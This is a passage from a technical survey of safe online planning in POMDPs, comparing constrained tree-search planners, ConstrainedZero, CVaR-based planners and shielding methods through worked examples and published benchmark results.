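| Roomba, laser sensor | 0.1 | 5.23; 0.020 | −4.57; 0 | −4.55; 0 |

In both Roomba problems, the two planners without options could not search deep enough to find the goal. They wandered, collecting step penalties, to avoid the risk of crossing the forbidden area.

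The rewards clearly favour COBeTS, but the costs are much less certain. On Roomba with a bump sensor, COBeTS had an average cost of 0.038 with a standard error of 0.038, as happens when one run out of 50 accounts for the whole cost. One more such run would have brought the average close to the budget. The other planners' scores also depend on their settings. For example, CPOMCPOW earned 30.31 on Light Dark in the tests by Stocco and colleagues but −9.2 here.

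*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* instead removes unsafe actions from the tree during the search, so its guarantee covers whatever part of the tree exists when time runs out.

### Trade-off curves in place of a price

T-UCT, the planner with a separate budget for each outcome, doesn't use a price, so it has no price that must converge first. Each node stores a curve of the best achievable combinations of cost and reward. At the cart's root, this curve consists of the two lines that join its three plans. T-UCT finds the corners on either side of the budget and mixes the two actions that lead to them, which gives the cart its usual mixture of GO and LOOK. New nodes start with the assumption that a zero-cost plan may exist, so one bad rollout does not make an action look permanently unsafe.

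Kurečka and colleagues compared T-UCT with CC-POMCP and with RAMCP, which searches for reward alone and then solves a linear program over the finished tree. One test was a driving task on a map of Manhattan, in which the agent accepts or refuses maintenance jobs and incurs a cost for arriving late. With half a second per decision, the planners kept the average cost within the budget in these shares of the 600 test configurations:

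- CC-POMCP: 94%
- T-UCT: 75%
- RAMCP: 25%

CC-POMCP had the best safety record because it refused almost every job, and T-UCT earned up to ten times as much. T-UCT exceeded the budget only by small amounts, and it passed in every configuration when the test allowed an extra 0.05 of cost. On small grids with traps that end the run, T-UCT met the budget in 78% of configurations and CC-POMCP in 59%.

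Kurečka and colleagues attribute CC-POMCP's caution to its budget update and to the slow convergence of λ. Slow convergence fits the Manhattan result well, because CC-POMCP ran only about 350 simulations per decision there, which gave λ very few updates in which to fall.

T-UCT's guarantee also holds only in the limit. For any margin ε, enough simulations will keep the expected cost within ε of the budget, but the theorem doesn't give that number. Updating the curves takes time, so on the small grids T-UCT ran about a third as many simulations as CC-POMCP in the same time. T-UCT also assumes that the state is visible. Its nodes are already histories, so a version for hidden states seems feasible, with particles at the root and observations in place of states.

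*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) criticises constrained online planners in general, including those with chance constraints, for handling reward and safety in a single tree search. CC-POMCP is a clear example because it uses the same simulations to estimate the cart's collision risk, adjust the price and look for reward.

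## Limiting the probability of failure at every belief

A planner can also keep risk out of the reward, which avoids having to choose a penalty weight for failure. It estimates each action's failure probability at every belief the search reaches, not only at the root, and rules out any action whose estimate is over the limit. The agent's safety then depends on how accurate these estimates are.

### Adding up risk through the tree

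Let p be the probability that action a causes a failure immediately. To estimate p, a planner simulates a from every particle and takes the weighted share that fail. The failure probability F over the rest of the task also includes what may go wrong later:

F(b, a) = p + (1 − p) · Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) F(b′)

F(b′) is the failure probability of the action the policy takes at the next belief. The factor 1 − p appears because only runs that survive this action can fail later.

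In the cart's LOOK plan, taking a reading cannot cause a collision, so p = 0. The reading is "clear" with probability 0.71, and going then has a risk of 0.042. The reading is "blocked" with probability 0.29, and the cart then takes the detour, which has no risk. So F = 0.71 × 0.042 + 0.29 × 0 ≈ 0.03, which matches the 3% worked out earlier.

The formula is exact only if the next belief leaves out the particles that have already failed. Suppose a delivery route crosses the same stretch of floor twice, and with probability 0.1 the floor is so slippery that the cart always skids. The true risk is 0.1, because a cart that survives the first crossing will also survive the second. If the failed particles stay in the belief, the second crossing also appears to have a risk of 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

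Moss and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that immediate and later failures are independent. That assumption fails in the slippery floor example, where the estimate is too high. In other cases it can be too low, but by at most p times the later risk, which is 0.0025 when both are 5%. Moss and colleagues also multiply the later risk by a discount, so distant hazards count for less. A designer who wants a true failure probability should set that discount to 1.

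Estimating F for every action takes time, so a planner can save time by discarding some actions early. RAO\*, the chance-constrained planner, drops an action when even an optimistic estimate of its risk is over the limit. With a limit of 0.05, GO fails this test at the root and LOOK passes. But a plan that starts with LOOK can still exceed the limit. If the planner chooses GO after LOOK whatever the reading, the risk is 20%. As Zhitnikov and Indelman point out, passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, so the planner still has to check every action that remains.

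### ConstrainedZero

The planner that Moss and colleagues built, ConstrainedZero, learns to predict F with a neural network. It extends BetaZero, a POMDP planner modelled on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining tree search with a network. The network receives a summary of the belief, usually the mean and standard deviation of each state variable. It has three outputs: a probability for each action, the expected return, and the probability of failure from that belief onwards. Training repeats three steps:

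1. Run many simulated tasks, using a tree search to choose every action.
2. At each step, record the belief, the search's preferences among the actions, the return from then on, and whether the run went on to fail.
3. Retrain the network to predict the last three from the first.

The failure output learns from yes-or-no labels, so the training runs must include enough failures. Summarising the belief by its mean and standard deviation can also hide a danger. If a robot is equally likely to be one metre to the left or one metre to the right of a pillar, its mean position is at the pillar. A robot that is probably touching the pillar could have the same mean and standard deviation.

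During the search, the network replaces rollouts. When a simulation reaches a new belief, the planner looks up the predicted value and failure probability there and passes both up the tree. Each action stores a running average of its risk, as it does for reward. At each node the planner picks the action with the highest

Q̄(b, a) + c · P(b, a) · √N(b) / (1 + N(b, a))

among those with F(b, a) ≤ Δ′(b). Q̄ is the estimated value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, P is the network's probability for the action, and Δ′(b) is the current risk limit at that belief. The same filter applies to the final choice at the root.

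### A limit that moves

A fixed limit fails when no action satisfies it. Moss and colleagues therefore give each belief its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at the designer's target Δ₀ and changes after every visit. They call the resulting search Δ-MCTS. The update is

Δ(b) ← Δ(b) + η (err − Δ₀)

where err is 1 if the estimated risk of the action just tried is above Δ(b), and 0 otherwise. The planner then clips Δ(b) to lie between the lowest and highest risk among the actions tried so far. The limit it applies, Δ′(b), is the larger of Δ(b) and Δ₀.

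Suppose the target is 5% and the cart is already in a narrow passage with two ways forward, one with a 6% risk and one with 9%. Clipping raises the threshold to 6%, so the planner takes the less risky way. The threshold can therefore rise above the target when the planner finds no option that meets it, but it never falls below the target.

The update comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès that keeps prediction intervals correct a chosen share of the time. Without clipping, the threshold is steady only when the estimated risk exceeds it on a share Δ₀ of visits. The update therefore controls how often the estimates exceed a moving threshold, not how often the agent fails.

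The step size η sets how quickly the threshold can rise. In an appendix, Moss and colleagues try several values on the Light Dark problem and find that larger steps give riskier behaviour and higher returns. They settle on 0.00001. A thousand updates of that size could raise the threshold by only one percentage point, so any large rise has to come from clipping.

### Results, with and without adaptation

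ConstrainedZero faced three test problems:

- **Light Dark.** The agent fails if it stops more than 1 away from the origin. The target failure probability is 1%.
- **Aircraft collision avoidance.** The model follows ACAS X, a real system for airliners. The aircraft can change its vertical speed by 5 metres per second in either direction. It fails if it is within 50 metres of the other aircraft's altitude when they meet. The first alert and any reversal carry a penalty of 1. The target is 1%.
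- **Carbon storage.** In the Spillpoint problem, any leak counts as a failure. The target is 5%.

The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed, then the average return. The returns include no penalty for failing, so a high return with many failures is not a good result.

| Planner | Light Dark | Collision avoidance | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%; 13.07 | 0%; −0.74 | 5%; 2.62 |
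| Same, with a fixed limit | 66%; 27.47 | 3%; −1.00 | 69%; 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%; 1.86 | 32%; 0.00 | 100%; 6.87 |
| Network's action probabilities, no search | 1%; 12.88 | 0%; −0.86 | 6%; 2.45 |
| Network's failure output, one step ahead | 80%; 0.05 | 0%; −1.62 | 0%; 0.00 |

The full planner met its target on all three problems. The fixed limit did far worse, even though it is the stricter rule. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit ignores the outcomes of the planner's own actions. The way they apply the filter probably matters too. A blocked action gets a score of zero, so when every action is blocked, they all tie and the planner chooses arbitrarily. The baseline that Lee and colleagues tested against CC-POMCP failed in much the same way.

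Most of the safety seems to come from training. The network's action probabilities did almost as well without search as with it, and on Light Dark the difference in return is smaller than the standard error. The failure output was a poor guide by itself on Light Dark. Picking the action with the lowest predicted risk failed in 80 of 100 runs. The network learned the risk of following the trained search policy, so its predictions may not hold for an agent that behaves differently.

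A hundred runs are too few to confirm a 1% target. A planner with a true failure rate of 3% would complete 100 runs without a failure about 5% of the time.

Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero on Light Dark, sweeping BetaZero's failure penalty from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero did better than BetaZero's whole trade-off curve with a single setting. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* objects that ConstrainedZero is only as good as its training simulator, and that nobody knows how large a network would have to be to predict the risk without error.

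### Checking each belief as the tree grows

Zhitnikov and Indelman avoid training by checking the beliefs themselves. Their constraint covers the probability that the agent is in a safe state now, at each belief, and leaves out the total risk of the rest of the run. Call the required probability q. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, they build a tree search that keeps only actions whose sampled beliefs all pass. It extends PFT-DPW, the planner that gives every node a full set of particles:

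1. Choose an action and move all the particles forward. This gives the belief before any new reading.
2. Draw a reading and update the particles, which gives the belief after it.
3. If the share of safe particles is below q in either belief, delete the action from that node and correct the averages above it.
4. Otherwise, add the new belief to the tree and continue.

Step 3 corrects the node's value by subtraction. Suppose the node after a "clear" reading has 100 visits, 60 to GO with an average return of 10 and 40 to DETOUR with an average return of 4, so its value is 7.6. If GO fails the check, the planner subtracts its 60 visits and their total return of 600, which leaves a value of 160 / 40 = 4. It then makes the matching change at every node on the way up to the root.

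Checking the belief before the sensor reading accounts for readings that the search never drew. Suppose the cart has a bump sensor and is about to go after a "clear" reading. The belief before the bump reading gives a 4.2% chance of a collision, and the belief after it gives either 0% or 100%. If the search draws only ten bump readings, there is a 65% chance that none is a bump, and checking only the resulting beliefs would then show no risk of collision.

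Before each step, the planner also discards unsafe particles and resamples from the rest, because a robot that is still operating must have been safe so far. Without this filtering, a robot mapping an area full of small obstacles reached a belief where the planner had deleted every action, including standing still, because particles already inside an obstacle stayed there whatever the robot did.

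### Safe with respect to the tree

The guarantee holds whenever the planner stops, because every belief in its tree has already passed the check. It covers only the sampled actions, readings and particles. The proofs assume that the particle filter is exact, but the check cannot detect a hazard that is missing from every particle.

The constraint also becomes stricter as the search tree grows. With the bump sensor, a long enough search will sample a bump after GO, and the resulting belief alone is enough to remove GO, even with q as low as 0.5. The paper therefore requires the starting belief and the robot's motion to be bounded. If motion noise could carry the robot any distance, every action would eventually produce an unsafe belief.

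The PushBox test shows how much the coverage matters. A robot has to push a puck into a goal while keeping itself and the puck away from the edge. Each row is based on 20 runs of at most 20 steps, with 1,500 simulations per decision.

| Required safety q | Check before the reading? | Runs that stayed safe | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 30% | 85% |
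| 0.7 | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | No | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | No | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, every belief in every tree was completely safe according to its particles, but 16 of the 20 runs still ended in a violation. Adding the check before the reading removed all the violations, but the robot then never reached the goal.

The limit applies separately at each step, so the risk builds up over a run. In one of the mapping tests, with q = 0.8, 18 of 50 runs ended in a collision. In the middle rows, q is close to the share of safe runs, but this is a coincidence of the problem.

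The paper also proves that the search converges. For a version with a polynomial exploration bonus and no rollouts, the probability of a large error after n visits is at most

C · exp(−h · n^κ)

for some positive constants C, h and κ. The proof assumes bounded rewards and some chance of sampling an action close to the best one. The theorem does not give the constants, so it cannot tell a designer how many simulations are enough, and the experiments used a different version of the algorithm, with a logarithmic bonus and rollouts.

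### The argument against a price

The paper's main objection to penalty-based planners is that their value estimates average over both safe and unsafe actions. A tree search has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, and their results stay in the averages all the way up to the root. Suppose exploratory moves make a simulated robot fall into a nearby pit 2% of the time at each of five steps. About 10% of the simulations then include a fall. With a penalty of 1,000 for falling, the estimated value drops by about 96, although the robot would never choose to step into the pit. The search can raise its estimate by keeping the robot far from the pit, where even exploratory moves are harmless.

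This happened in a version of the Roomba problem. Neither planner crossed the forbidden area in 70 runs, but the penalty-based planner, CPFT-DPW, never reached the goal and averaged a return of −46,500, against −28,086 for the planner that deletes unsafe actions. The Light Dark experiment tested the opposite problem, in which the penalty has not had time to rise. With only 15 simulations per decision, CPFT-DPW fell off a cliff or into a pit in 16 of 70 runs, while the planner that deletes unsafe actions never did.

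The tests arguably put price-based search at a disadvantage. They set the cost budget to zero, and since cost is never negative, the price could only rise, which drives the robot away from its goal. With a positive budget, the price could also fall. In Light Dark, the fifteen simulations allowed at most 15 price updates, so the method was bound to be at its weakest there, although a robot with very little time may face the same limit.

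The averaging problem can also be partly fixed. Jamgochian and colleagues added minimal-cost propagation to these planners, which keeps exploratory costs out of the estimates. The paper correctly notes that taking the best value at each node does not remove the problem, because the best action changes during the search and the old values remain in the averages higher in the tree. However, the remaining error shrinks with more simulations.

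On Light Dark, the price-based planner also earned more reward, −76 against −115, though partly by making the dangerous jump. In PushBox, the robot never finished under the strictest check that kept it safe. A budget lets the planner take a small risk when the designer can say how much is acceptable, whereas a check on each belief does not add up the risk over the whole run.

### Limiting the worst cases during the search

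Some planners use CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of cases, instead of the failure probability. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) introduces CVaR-MCTS, which maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of a run's total cost at or below a limit τ. It assumes that the agent can see the state.

The search chooses the action with the highest

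Q(s, a) + β_R · u − λ ( CVaR(s, a) + β_C · u − B ), where u = √( ln N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) )

Each state has its own penalty weight λ and remaining risk budget B, and λ increases when the estimated CVaR exceeds B. The planner adds an uncertainty term weighted by β_R to the reward estimate, which encourages exploration, and one weighted by β_C to the risk estimate, which discourages actions it has rarely tried.

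The guarantee is of the PAC kind, short for "probably approximately correct". If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR is at most τ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the search has visited every node inside the tree at least

N = 4 ln(2K/δ) / (α² ε²)

times, where K is the number of costs and each step costs between 0 and 1. For the worst 10% of cases, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is about 148,000 visits per node. In real time, only nodes close to the root could get that many. The formula also ignores the number of steps, although the total cost, and with it the sampling error, can grow with every step. It is safest to read it as a figure for short runs.

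A second theorem shows that the total reward lost during the search, compared with the best policy that respects the limit, grows no faster than order √(T ln T) over T simulations, as in ordinary UCT. A variant, W-MCTS, adds a margin to the risk estimate. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so a margin of 0.1 after 100 visits falls to 0.01 after 10,000. Zhang and colleagues report that both planners controlled tail risk better than earlier risk-sensitive methods in their simulated environments.

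### Lowering tail risk without a limit

With a hidden state, tail-risk planners have mostly changed the objective and set no limit. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, minimise a cost defined by

Q(b, a) = c(b, a) + γ · CVaR_α [ V(b′) ]

The planner averages the immediate cost over the belief as usual, but evaluates future cost by the worst fraction α of next beliefs. The later method from Pariente and Indelman, described earlier, applies CVaR to the immediate cost instead.

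On the cart the two can recommend opposite things. Take a collision penalty of 20 and α = 0.2, and write the results as values, so that higher is better:

| Action | Ordinary average | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of the immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 6 | 6 | −10 |
| LOOK, then the best action | 6.66 | 3 | 4.26 |
| DETOUR | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A risk-neutral cart looks first, but under iterated CVaR the cart enters without looking and has a 20% chance of a collision. The worst fifth of LOOK's next beliefs all follow a "blocked" reading, so LOOK is worth only −1 + 4 = 3. GO's collisions are part of its immediate cost, which the formula averages. If the formula takes the CVaR of the immediate cost instead, the collision counts in full because the worst fifth of states are all blocked, and the cart looks first.

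Iterated CVaR is also harder to estimate. The error bound contains the factor

Σ_k (D − k) / α^k, for k from 0 to D − 1

for a search D steps deep, and a further 1/√α. With three steps and α = 0.1 the sum is 123, against 6 when α = 1. Matching the risk-neutral bound takes about 4,200 times as many sampled beliefs, ignoring a logarithm. The search cannot keep a running average either, since CVaR depends on all the outcomes together, so the planner drops rollouts and recomputes each value from its children.

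For CVaR of the immediate cost, the error that grows as α shrinks comes from the particles. For the cart with α = 0.1, the theorem that bounds this error applies only with about 66,000 particles or more, and the experiments used 200. Even with 66,000 particles, the bound is larger than the full range of possible returns.

The first tests of iterated CVaR used two problems, with α = 0.1, four seconds per decision and 200 runs per planner. On Laser Tag, it lowered the iterated CVaR of the cost by 17% in the version based on POMCPOW and 37% in the version based on PFT-DPW. On Light Dark, the reductions were 35% and 51%. These scores measure the quantity that the planner optimises, and each estimate used only five sampled beliefs per step, so the "worst 10%" was the worst of five.

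The later comparison covers all three objectives and counts dangerous events, such as hitting an obstacle or spending a step in a danger area. The table gives the average number of these events per run over 500 runs, first for the PFT-DPW version and then for the POMCPOW version.

| Problem | Risk-neutral | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of the immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 2.16; 2.28 | 0.97; 0.31 | 0.61; 0.45 |
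| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.83; 2.79 | 3.60; 2.18 | 1.78; 1.66 |
| Laser Tag with danger areas | 2.38; 4.03 | 1.59; 0.02 | 0.14; 0.04 |
| Pac-Man | 0.73; 0.90 | 0.76; 0.63 | 0.53; 0.57 |

Planning with the CVaR of the immediate cost beat risk-neutral planning every time. Iterated CVaR was sometimes better, but on the pushing task one version of it had more collisions than the risk-neutral planner. The test problems suit CVaR planning. In Laser Tag, for example, a step in a danger area gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so a risk-neutral planner gains nothing by avoiding the area. All the planners' settings were also tuned to minimise the CVaR cost.

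On the pushing task, the route to the goal passes close to the obstacle. The cautious planners reached the goal in 27% and 33% of runs, compared with 68% and 64% for the risk-neutral ones, and still averaged more than one and a half collisions per run. Pariente and Indelman attribute the low success rate to the choice of α. A designer who needs a particular collision rate would have to find the right α by trial and error, as with a penalty in the reward.

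## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield removes unsafe actions from the planner's choices, and the planner then maximises reward over the actions that remain. Penalty weights, risk limits and CVaR levels are all numbers for the designer to tune, but a shield that tolerates no risk needs no such number. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds a shield to POMCP.

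They require the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to be 0 and the probability of eventually reaching a goal state to be 1. This almost-sure reach-avoid specification adds a goal to almost-sure avoidance.

### The winning region

Because the shield allows no risk, it needs only the belief support. A problem with n states has infinitely many beliefs but at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports.

Before the agent starts, a program computes the winning region, the set of supports from which some policy can meet the requirement. Listing every support is impractical even for a small problem, since 37 states give about 137 billion of them. Sheng and colleagues instead use an existing method that enlarges the region until it stops growing. The method relies on a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true.

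At run time, the shield checks each action as follows:

1. Take every state in the current support and find all the states that the action can lead to.
2. Group those states by the observations they can produce. Each group is a possible next support.
3. Remove the action if any group lies outside the winning region.

In the paper's example, a robot crosses a slippery 6 × 6 grid. Each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot is in the second or third cell of the top row, and the fifth contains an obstacle. A move east could end in the third, fourth or fifth cell, so the shield removes that action. Without the shield, POMCP drove into the obstacle.

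The region must also be productive, which means that from every support in it, some path leads to the goal without leaving the region. This makes the goal reachable but doesn't guarantee that the agent gets there, since a robot could drive back and forth safely inside the region forever.

### Joining the shield to POMCP

Sheng and colleagues place the check in two parts of the search. Prior pruning runs it once per real step, at the root, and deletes the forbidden actions before the search begins. The simulations below the root remain unshielded, so an allowed action may look valuable because some simulated routes run through obstacles, which the robot will not be able to do.

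On-the-fly backtracking runs the check throughout the tree. Whenever the simulator returns a next state, the planner adds it to the particles in the corresponding node and checks whether the resulting set is in the winning region. If it isn't, the planner deletes the action that led there. Value estimates then come mostly from paths that the shield would allow.

The winning region itself can be centralised, covering the whole problem, or factored. The factored version splits the problem into smaller models, such as the rooms of a building:

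1. Compute the winning region of the room that contains the goal.
2. In each neighbouring room, treat the safe ways into the first room as the goal, and compute that room's region.
3. Repeat outwards until no region changes, and combine them.

Everything in the combined region is winning, but the region can be too small. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a cell whose only safe route crosses into the next room and comes back. No single room's calculation covers the whole route, so the factored shield treats the cell as losing.

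The two choices give four shielded planners. These planners and plain POMCP each ran ten times on each of nine problems, with 40,000 simulations per step. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with fixed obstacles. In Refuel, it must also avoid running out of fuel. In this version of RockSample, it must never sample a bad rock. Reaching the goal earns 1,000. The table shows each planner's average return and the average number of unsafe states plain POMCP entered per run, since the shielded planners entered none.

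| Problem | States | POMCP: return; unsafe states | Centralised, root only | Centralised, whole tree | Factored, root only | Factored, whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 978.9; 1.0 | 929.9 | 968.1 | 921.7 | 968.7 |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 972.0; 2.0 | 977.1 | 980.1 | 962.9 | 979.8 |
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 974.0; 1.9 | 944.0 | 962.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 272 | 861.4; 20.4 | 795.9 | 939.9 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
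| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 741.9; 40.0 | −261.6 | 904.5 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199.0; 192.1 | timed out | timed out | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| RockSample, 3 rocks | 4,157 | 1,001.1; 0.7 | 492.6 | 1,020.9 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 37,000 | 1,013.3; 0.5 | timed out | timed out | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| RockSample, 6 rocks | 1.2 million | 1,008.0; 1.9 | timed out | timed out | −119.0 | 540.4 |

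Zero violations is encouraging, but each planner had only ten runs per problem. A planner that failed in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten without a violation. The factored planner that checks the whole tree had no violations in 90 runs across the nine problems, so its average failure rate is probably below about 3%.

Plain POMCP's penalties were also small relative to its reward. It lost 5 for hitting an obstacle and 20 for sampling a bad rock, but gained 1,000 for reaching the destination. The comparison does not show how a planner with a larger penalty would have done.

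Safety sometimes came with a higher return. On the largest Refuel problem, plain POMCP probably ran out of fuel early and stood still for the rest of the run, which would explain both its 192 unsafe states and its return of −199. The shield kept the search away from states with no fuel.

Checking only at the root performed much worse. On the 9 × 9 Refuel problem it scored −261.6, so few of those runs can have reached the goal, although the goal was reachable throughout. The planner seems to have favoured routes that the shield then blocked one step at a time.

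The centralised calculation exceeded its one-hour limit on three problems. The factored calculation finished all nine, usually in a few seconds. During planning, applying the factored shield throughout the search tree took 0.4 to 2.2 times as long per step as plain POMCP. It was faster on Refuel, where pruning removed much of the tree.

### The cart behind a shield

For the cart, the unsafe outcome is a collision and the goal is to finish the trip. DETOUR is always available, so every support is in the winning region. The shield removes GO at the start and after either reading, because the support always includes a blocked corridor.

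LOOK passes the check because it cannot cause harm and the cart can still detour afterwards. The planner can then get a reward of 4 by detouring at once or 3 by looking first, so it detours.

That is the intended behaviour when the support is correct. Now suppose that the cart gets a free reading at the start of each trip, and that the shield estimates the support from 20 particles. After a "clear" reading, all 20 particles show a clear corridor 42% of the time. The shield then treats GO as safe, and the planner takes it for a reward of 10. The cart enters the corridor on about 30% of trips and collides on 1.3% of all trips, although the shield is meant to prevent every collision. Its average reward rises from 4 to 5.8, so a test that scored only reward would rank the broken shield higher.

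Sheng and colleagues take the support from POMCP's particles, starting with 10,000. That many would almost never miss the cart's pallet, but they would miss a hazard with a probability of one in 10,000 about 37% of the time. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the particles may miss unsafe states and say that a large enough set can still offer guarantees, but they don't specify how large.

Prior pruning can also miss rare unsafe outcomes because it simulates each action only once from each particle. If 100 particles are on a patch where the wheels slip one time in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that no simulated move slips. The check over the whole tree uses only the states that simulations have already brought to a node, and there may be very few of these under a rarely tried action.

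Tracking the exact support would close these gaps and appears computationally feasible. Computing the winning region already requires an explicit list of possible transitions and observations, which POMCP alone does not need. With the same list, a program can update the support after each real step by keeping every state that is reachable from the previous support and can produce the new observation. For the largest test problem, with 1.2 million states, storing one bit per state takes 150 kilobytes. The shield would still not block hazards that the model leaves out.

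### Hazards that move

A designer can compute the winning region for fixed obstacles in advance. Pedestrians change it at every step, and nobody has an exact model of how they will walk. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, replace the missing model with predictions and a measured margin of error. At each step, their planner does the following:

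1. A neural network predicts where each person will be one, two and three steps ahead.
2. The planner compares its past predictions with where people actually went, and sets a radius that covers most of the recent errors.
3. It marks a robot position as unsafe if the distance to a predicted person is less than a safety buffer plus that radius.
4. Working backwards from the third step, it finds the belief supports from which the robot can avoid all the marked positions.
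5. POMCP searches, and the planner deletes any action that leaves those supports in the first three steps. Beyond that, nothing is checked.

Step 2 is adaptive conformal prediction, the method behind the moving threshold in ConstrainedZero. The radius is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − m)⌉-th smallest of the last K errors. The setting m starts near the permitted failure rate δ and changes by

m ← m + η (δ − miss)

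where miss is 1 if the last error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers m, which tends to widen the radius.

In the paper's worked example, K = 30, δ = 0.05, η = 0.0008 and m = 0.0495, which makes the radius the largest of the last 30 errors. Because η is so small, a different error would be selected only after about 375 steps without a miss, or 23 misses in quick succession. On a short trip, the method therefore amounts to assuming the worst error of the last 30 steps.

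The guarantee covers the average over time. After T steps, the average probability of keeping the required distance is at least

1 − δ − (m₀ + η) / (Tη)

where m₀ is the starting value of m. The last term vanishes in the long run, but with η = 0.0008 and m₀ = 0.05 it equals 63.5 / T. After 100 steps the theorem promises only 31.5%, and it takes about 6,400 steps to come within one percentage point of 95%.

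The proof also assumes that the robot sees each person's position exactly, so only its own position is uncertain. The robot must always have a safe option, but a crowd closing in from all sides could leave it with none. Sheng and colleagues note that the particles must also represent the belief well.

The tests of the shield used recordings of real pedestrians, with 100 runs per setting. The figures are the share of time the robot kept its distance from pedestrians in the largest crowd from each recording.

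| Recording | People | POMCP | Shield without the error margin | Shield with the error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

The full shield reached the 95% target in all nine settings, and the version without the error margin reached it in four. Planning took 0.35 seconds per step instead of 0.28. In the GC crowd, the robot's journey took 74 seconds instead of 40.

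A robot can be safe for a high share of the time and still break the safety limit on most trips. The buffer was half a grid cell, but in the GC crowds the robot's closest approach to a person averaged about a quarter of a cell, so a typical trip there must have broken the limit at least once. The pedestrians were recorded, so they could not step aside for the robot as real ones usually would.

### Rules learned from the planner's own decisions

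A designer who accepts some risk needs a shield that uses probabilities. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023), in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, build one from human-readable rules. Their system, XPOMCP, works in three stages.

An expert first writes a rule with some values left blank. In one example, a robot chooses its speed along a path whose segments are clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. Under this rule, the robot should go fast if the probability that the segment is clear is at least x₁, or the probability that it is heavily obstructed is at most x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the blanks.

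Next, a solver chooses the rule's missing values using records of earlier POMCP runs. It picks the values that fit as many of the recorded decisions as possible, so a few bad decisions need not spoil the rule. The expert can add requirements that the values must satisfy, such as a collision risk below 5%.

During operation, the shield removes an action at the root if the current belief breaks the rule for that action, unless the belief lies within a distance τ of a stored belief that satisfies the rule. If no action is left, the planner takes a default safe action.

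In the cart example, a rule that allows GO only when the risk is below 5% leads to the LOOK plan, which has a reward of 7.26, compared with 4 under the support-based shield.

The tolerance can let the shield allow actions that exceed the risk limit. Mazzi and colleagues measure distance between beliefs with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1. If the stored beliefs include one at the 5% limit, a tolerance of 0.1 allows GO at risks of up to about 13%. With a tolerance of 0.17, the cart goes in without checking first, at a risk of 20%. A hard limit on an action's risk therefore needs a tolerance of zero for that action.

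The speed rule also has a gap. At full speed, the risk of a collision is 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed one and 25% in a heavily obstructed one. The 5% limit is checked only at the belief where both probabilities are exactly at their thresholds. With x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.05, the risk there is 4.3%, which is within the limit. But a robot that is certain the segment is lightly obstructed also satisfies the rule, because the probability of heavy obstruction is zero, and its risk is 11%. If the rule joined its two conditions with "and" instead of "or", the tested belief would be the worst case and the limit would hold.

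Even a correct rule limits the risk of one action from the current belief and does not account for the risk that accumulates over a run. Mazzi and colleagues can also write rules that look further ahead, such as those for a robot that must not leave a charging station without enough battery.

They tested the shield on four problems, including Tiger and RockSample. To see whether the rules catch bad decisions, they deliberately misconfigured POMCP, usually by giving it the wrong exploration constant, but on RockSample by running fewer simulations. They report that the shield can raise the planner's total reward, which supports using it to protect against poor tuning, a common problem. However, higher reward is not evidence of a particular collision rate.

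### Sensors with uncertain error rates

Every calculation so far has assumed that the cart's sensor is right exactly 85% of the time, but in practice engineers estimate this figure from tests. The problem is worse when the sensor is a neural network that interprets camera images, because its errors may follow no simple formula. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) gives each error rate a range instead of a single value.

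They assume that the designer knows exactly how actions change the state, and already has a shield for an agent that can see the state. Their method extends that shield to an uncertain agent:

1. From labelled test data, compute a confidence interval for the probability of each observation in each state.
2. After every real observation, compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of each state, allowing the error rates to be anywhere in their intervals. The set of beliefs within these bounds is the envelope.
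3. For each action, find the belief in the envelope that makes the action look most dangerous.
4. Allow the action only if, even under that belief, it is safe with probability at least β.

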